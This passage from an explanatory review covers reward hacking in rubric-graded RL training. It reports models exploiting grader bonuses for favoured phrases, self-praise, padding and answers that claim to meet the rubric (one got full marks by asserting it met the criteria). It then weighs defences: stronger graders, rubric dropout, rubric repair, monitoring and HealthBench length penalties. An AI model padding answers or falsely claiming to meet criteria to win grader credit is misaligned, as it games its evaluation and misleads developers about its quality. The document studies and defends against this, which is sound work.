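They tested four features on two tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. The features were a favoured expression ("empower" for instructions, "feel free" for HealthBench), a polite or reassuring closing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

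| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Empower" | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

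The model never began to exploit the bonus in the other two settings, which rewarded a polite closing for instructions and a three-part format for HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in the model's answers. Training can only reinforce what the model already produces sometimes, which is also why Egashira and colleagues' rarest triggers disappeared.

The odds ratio is meant to explain the timing. It compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 unsuccessful answers do, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. On this account, a feature with a ratio above 1 spreads early because training reinforces it along with good answers, while a feature with a low ratio has to spread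 even though the rubric score favors answers without it.

The six settings fit this fairly well, with a rank correlation of about −0.83, but with only six points, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the features and report that the pattern held throughout, but their figures do not support this. They compared the three-part format with "feel free" at three bonus sizes, over both the first 30 steps and the first 60. The format had the higher odds ratio in five of the six comparisons, yet the model always began exploiting it much later. How common a feature is at the start, and how hard it is to produce, may matter just as much. When asked directly, the model produced the three-part format only 66% of the time and the favoured words every time.

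Models that exploited a bonus scored lower on benchmarks than the model trained without one. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, and training without a bonus raised this to 33.3. All three exploited bonuses left the score below 31.7. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the favoured words and polite closings removed most of that gain. Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on both benchmarks.

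The most useful result for a padding test is that "feel free", a phrase that is easy to add, spread from 20% to 60% of answers within 18 steps. A smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the start of this spread from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. Even 0.3 is a large reward for two words, and the researchers chose both the words and the bonus. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a grader rewards a phrase, but not whether ordinary graders reward such phrases.

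### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Ordinary graders do seem to give credit for phrases that mention the rubric or describe the answer's own correctness, structure or length. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written while able to see the rubric, and then trained it on science prompts with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the small model's answers.

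One task required a derivation in statistical physics. The flagged answer was close to pure keyword stuffing. In it, the model wrote that the answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer in which another model worked through the equations.

The researchers then regraded the flagged answers with the same grader, telling it to give no credit for such claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. Some of that drop could have come from the grader becoming stricter about everything, and regrading a sample of unflagged answers would have shown how much. But a loss this large is hard to explain unless the grader had originally given a lot of false credit.

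The first stage of training seems to matter. In the paper's method, the small model writes its own answers, and the larger model, which is given the rubric, assigns probabilities to each next word for the small model to learn from. After the same second stage, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score by just 0.005. The usual method may have taught the model to write about requirements, which the grader then rewarded.

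### Better graders and criteria against gaming

A stronger grader is the most direct remedy. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical prompts and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science prompts. But the stronger grader costs much more to run, and the judges still preferred the original model to the one trained with it.

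Improving the grader's instructions takes fewer resources. For its final comparisons, *OPD Before RL* required the grader to quote the passage that satisfies each content criterion, and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. An answer that only claims to meet a criterion has no such passage to quote. The requirement should also help keep the grader from rewarding answers that merely mention the right topic, though a quoted sentence can still be too vague to deserve credit.

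Developers can also train the grader. *AdvancedIF* trained one on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 F1. In one published example, the prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model rewarded by the untrained grader wrote the invitation, discussed its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the text repeatedly. The model rewarded by the trained grader wrote a single invitation without padding, but it still broke the limit, with ten exclamation marks.

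The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and one against cut-off endings. These had more force than they would in most rubrics because *AdvancedIF* gives a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that fails the criterion against self-evaluation therefore gets no reward, even if the self-evaluation won it false credit on other criteria. In a weighted sum, the answer would lose only that criterion's weight, and a model could still gain from the padding. The criteria would probably have less effect if developers copied them without the all-or-nothing reward.

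The evidence for the two criteria consists of examples. Without the criteria, the model answered a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class with jokes and notes on how each one met the requirements, then repeated the set several times. With them, it wrote five jokes and stopped. The paper does not report how often either behaviour occurred.

A program can reliably catch some padding, such as a copied paragraph, without a language model, but it can't reliably catch elaboration that adds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs for every criterion that allows it, shows the grader only the context it needs for the rest, and treats repetitive text as a critical violation.

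### Changing the rubric

A model can learn a trick more easily if the same criteria reward it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore drop a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, dropping the same ones for all answers to a prompt. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on benchmarks outside the training data.

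Training against a fixed rubric without dropout clearly produced padding in the study's largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Its score on science questions reached 67.5% and then fell to about 46% by step 600, even though its training reward stayed high. Its answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

Dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. On medical questions, the average late score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Yang and colleagues show that random dropping shrinks every answer's average advantage over its group by the same factor, and the training method then rescales it. Filler that gets false credit on the full rubric is therefore still rewarded on average, though less consistently, which may explain why the gains were modest. Removing similar criteria together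 worked somewhat better, because near-copies of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick.

Another approach repairs the rubric before training. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but fails the task. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. One early rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go, and led to the best trained model in 13 of 15 settings. If the model writing the flawed answers were told to pad them, the same procedure could find rubrics that need a criterion for relevance.

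Rubric fixes made before training can miss habits that emerge only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers as training proceeds and adds criteria for newly noticed errors or strengths. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over fixed, human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard. Longer answers could account for some of the gain on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, because both use pairwise judges. The GPQA result is a better guide because its questions have fixed correct answers.

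Developers can also stop training before the damage accumulates, if they notice it. They can't rely on the training score, which was still rising at the end of training under a weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same words without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and under the weak graders it then stopped narrowing or widened again.

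Reading individual answers works less well than comparing answers over time. In the CHERRL experiments, a monitor that examined sampled answers one step at a time missed the bonus in all three HealthBench runs, while an agent that compared early and late answers detected it in every run. A closing such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single reply, as a memorised essay template does to a rater who has not seen it before.

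## Length-adjusted HealthBench scores

In April 2026 OpenAI began subtracting points for long answers on HealthBench. The rule subtracts a fixed amount per character, so anyone can calculate the adjusted score by hand from a model's raw score and average answer length. AlpacaEval's length correction requires a regression for each model.

### The rule

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which introduced OpenAI's length adjustment, explains that a longer answer may contain more useful information but also has more chances to meet presence-based criteria. Needless length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians, and a developer could use length to raise scores without improving the model.

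On a scale of 0 to 100, the rule is

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is the number of characters in the final answer. The charge c is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a raw HealthBench score of 55.6, with answers averaging 1,764 characters. That is 236 characters below the reference length, so the adjustment adds 2.99 × 236 / 500 = 1.4 points, raising the score to 57.0.

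The ranking of models depends on c but not on the reference length of 2,000 characters. With a reference length of 3,000, every HealthBench score would be about 6 points higher, so the differences between models would stay the same.

HealthBench Professional is a newer benchmark of 525 conversations written by physicians, covering clinical consultations, documentation and research. As in HealthBench, each conversation has its own rubric, but here the user is always a clinician. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional over HealthBench for the strongest models. The company believes HealthBench scores are nearing a ceiling set by noise, and it found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did.

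Other organisations have adopted the length adjustment. Anthropic reports raw and adjusted scores for both benchmarks in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses the adjusted version of HealthBench Professional.

### How OpenAI estimated the charge

OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which make a model write more or less, and fitted a straight line to the effect of length on the score. For example, if a model scored 52 with 1,500-character answers and 58 with 2,500-character answers, the slope would be 3 points per 500 characters.

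Comparing the same model at different verbosity settings is a better basis for a correction than comparing different models, because the model's knowledge stays the same. It also ensures that the data include both short and long answers, which AlpacaEval's regression cannot guarantee.

But a model that writes more usually adds facts as well as words, so the slope includes credit for content as well as any undeserved credit for length. Expansion pairs like Soumik's would separate the two.

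OpenAI uses a different length penalty for each of its two main benchmarks, HealthBench Hard (a subset of difficult conversations) and HealthBench Consensus (which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on). The system cards do not explain why the penalties differ, but the scores may partly explain it. The table uses the average raw score of the five models in the GPT-5.5 card.

| Benchmark | Charge per 500 characters | Average raw score | Points left to gain | Charge as a share of those points |
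|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 3.0% |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 60.4 | 39.6 | 7.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 37.2 | 62.8 | 6.2% |

The largest penalty is about 20 times the smallest, but as a share of the points left to gain, the penalties differ by a factor of only 2.5. As with padding, answers that already meet nearly every criterion have few points left to gain.

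HealthBench Professional's length penalty is still low relative to the number of points available, possibly because its answers are already long. The five models averaged between 3,308 and 4,863 characters, so adding 500 is a smaller relative increase, and the answers may already contain the most valuable content. The benchmark's rubrics may also penalise excess more often.

### Scores before and after the adjustment

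The adjustment changes scores a lot on HealthBench and less on HealthBench Professional. These are the results for six of the nine models in OpenAI's cards. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are the ones OpenAI corrected in September 2026, after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

| Model | HealthBench: raw | Characters | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
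| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score of all nine models and the lowest length-adjusted score. By raw score, OpenAI's models got worse at answering health questions between GPT-5 (63.1) and GPT-6 Astra (56.9), but their adjusted scores barely changed.

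GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 1.1 raw points with answers 1,318 characters longer. It would stay ahead after adjustment only if the length penalty were below 0.42 points per 500 characters, about a seventh of OpenAI's figure, so its place behind GPT-5 in the adjusted ranking is fairly secure.

GPT-5.1's last place is less certain. It beat GPT-5.4 by 8.5 raw points with 1,947 extra characters, so it would stay ahead under any length penalty below about 2.2 points per 500 characters. If more than 27% of the measured gain from length came from useful content, a penalty that removed only the rest would put GPT-5.1 above GPT-5.4.

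On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment leaves the order of the nine models unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.9 raw points higher than GPT-5.5 and gave shorter answers, so it ranks higher under any length penalty. The size of the penalty matters more when comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.5's answers were 510 characters longer. Its gain was 5.3 points before the adjustment and 3.7 after.

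Claude Opus 5 loses even more than GPT-5.1 on that benchmark, falling from a raw score of 73.4 to an adjusted score of 59.8, according to Anthropic. If Anthropic used the same penalty of 1.47, the 13.6-point gap implies that the model's answers averaged about 6,600 characters, roughly twice as long as GPT-6 Astra's. On HealthBench, the model scored 67.1 raw and 57.8 adjusted, which implies an average of about 3,600 characters.

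Claude Opus 5 therefore has a higher raw score than GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional but a lower length-adjusted one. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as its grader, and different graders can score the same answers quite differently.

OpenAI estimated the length penalty from its own models' answers, so it may not suit another company's models and grader. If Claude fills extra space with more useful content, or if Claude Opus 4.8 as grader favours long answers less than OpenAI's grader does, the penalty subtracts too much. Anthropic could check this by having Claude answer at several lengths and measuring how much the score rises with length.

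### A fitted adjustment

*NoeVera*, a November 2026 paper on an AI research assistant, estimates the effect of length from the answers under evaluation. Its authors fitted a mixed-effects model to each system's scores:

score = a + b × ln(length) + task baseline

The model treats the task baselines as random draws from a common distribution, which keeps a few unusual tasks from having too much influence. The fitted line then predicts each system's average score at 1,240 words.

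The adjustment changed no rankings. It changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly only because the systems' answers were similar in length. If b were 0.05, for example, a system's answers would have to be about 22% longer than 1,240 words to lose 0.01.

If a grader gives no extra credit to long answers, a fitted adjustment has the advantage that b should be near zero and long answers should lose nothing, whereas OpenAI's rule would still deduct points from them.

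A logarithmic penalty is also probably more realistic than a linear one. Going from 500 words to 1,000 has the same effect under *NoeVera*'s formula as going from 2,000 to 4,000, whereas OpenAI's linear formula makes the penalty for the second increase four times as large.

However, the reliability of the fitted slope depends on how much response length varies in the data. Each system answered 48 test tasks three times, without being asked to vary the length. A system's three answers to the same task may be nearly equal in length, which would make the effect of length hard to estimate. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also distort the estimate. OpenAI avoided these problems by deliberately varying length.

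A fixed length penalty also makes results easier to compare. Two companies can apply the same published rule, and adding a new model doesn't require a new regression. If each system has its own slope, two adjusted scores may differ partly because their estimates of b differ.

### What the charge misses

The length penalty is the same for a drug interaction warning and an equally long paragraph about lighthouses. The warning still scores higher if the rubric awards points for it. In the insulin rubric from the section on off-topic sentences, safety monitoring instructions are worth 7 of 22 points, or 32 on the 100-point scale, while using 600 characters to explain them lowers the score by only 3.6. But useful advice that the physician left out of the rubric earns no points and lowers the score as much as filler of the same length.

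The length penalty is also too small to deter short additions such as stuffed keywords or stock phrases, although it substantially lowers scores for long padding. A 100-character sentence lowers a HealthBench score by 0.6 points. In the insulin rubric, the criterion about consulting a professional is worth 4 of 22 points, or about 18 on a 100-point scale. If an answer doesn't meet that criterion, adding a sentence full of its keywords raises the expected score as long as the grader has more than about a 3% chance of wrongly accepting it.

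The length adjustment also doesn't show where false credit occurred. Suppose two answers of 2,500 characters both have a raw score of 60, but 10 of one answer's points come from grading errors. Both receive an adjusted score of 57, so finding the errors still requires a paired test.

The linear adjustment works poorly for very long and very short answers. A 10,000-character answer loses 48 points on HealthBench, even though the benefit of extra text probably levels off well before that length. An empty answer with a raw score of zero would receive 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard, if OpenAI applies the rule as written. On a difficult conversation, an empty answer could therefore outscore a 2,000-character answer that would score 10.

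OpenAI does not mention the length penalty in the models' prompts, so the penalty does not directly affect how long their answers are during the test. But developers know about it and could train models to write less. That would be welcome if the models dropped filler, but the adjusted score could also rise if they dropped useful explanations that the rubric doesn't mention.

### The case for a simple charge

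The main argument for the length penalty is that it removes most of the reward for writing more and needs no extra grading. Because it is based on a character count, it also applies to the kind of empty elaboration that misled GPT-4o-mini in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Answers tend to get longer during training, and a length penalty at OpenAI's rate would have removed about 8 of the 10 points that Mahmoud and colleagues' better-graded model gained on HealthBench.

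OpenAI publishes the raw score and the average length beside the adjusted score, which also limits the harm from a badly chosen length penalty. Readers who think 2.99 is too high can substitute their own figure and see whether the ranking changes.

These are good reasons to report the adjusted score, but they do not show that it measures quality better than the unadjusted score. The system cards include no test of whether clinicians prefer answers from the models with higher adjusted scores. Such a test would be most informative for pairs like GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whose order depends on the length adjustment.

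### Conciseness criteria

A rubric writer could instead add criteria against needless length, as HealthBench already does. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), HealthBench's assessment of communication covers response length and level of detail. OpenAI measured the gain of 2.99 points per 500 characters with those criteria already included, so they evidently do not cancel the reward for length. This is unsurprising, since communication criteria of all kinds make up only 8% of the total.

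A stronger criterion would work differently from a charge. Suppose the insulin rubric deducted 2 of its 22 points from an answer that is overly verbose, and the grader applied this to any answer more than 1,000 characters over the reference length. These are the points each method would remove:

| Characters above 2,000 | Charge per character | Conciseness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
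| 500 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The length criterion deducts no points until the grader judges an answer too long, and further padding after that loses no more points. A model in training could learn to stop just short of the limit or, if it had already lost the points, to keep writing. The length adjustment rewards cutting every sentence that adds fewer points than the adjustment deducts for its length.

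But a physician can write rubric criteria to suit the question. A clinician who asks for a full discharge summary needs more text than one who asks for a single dose, and HealthBench Professional includes both documentation and consultation tasks. The length penalty applies at the same rate to both, so a model loses points for writing a long document even when the clinician asked for one.

A rubric criterion can also penalise padding directly. For example, "Includes material unrelated to the patient's question" could catch two sentences about lighthouses, for which the length adjustment would deduct less than a point. But a language model has to apply the criterion, and if it mistakes elaboration for substance, it may not penalise the padded answers the criterion is meant to catch.

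Nobody appears to have compared length adjustment with a conciseness criterion on the same answers. A fair experiment would expand each answer to a range of medical questions in two ways, once with useful information and once with padding, to the same length. Clinicians would rank all three versions without seeing the rubric. Length adjustment would deduct equally from both expansions, so their scores could differ only if the rubric gave credit for the useful information. A good conciseness criterion would penalise only the padded version.
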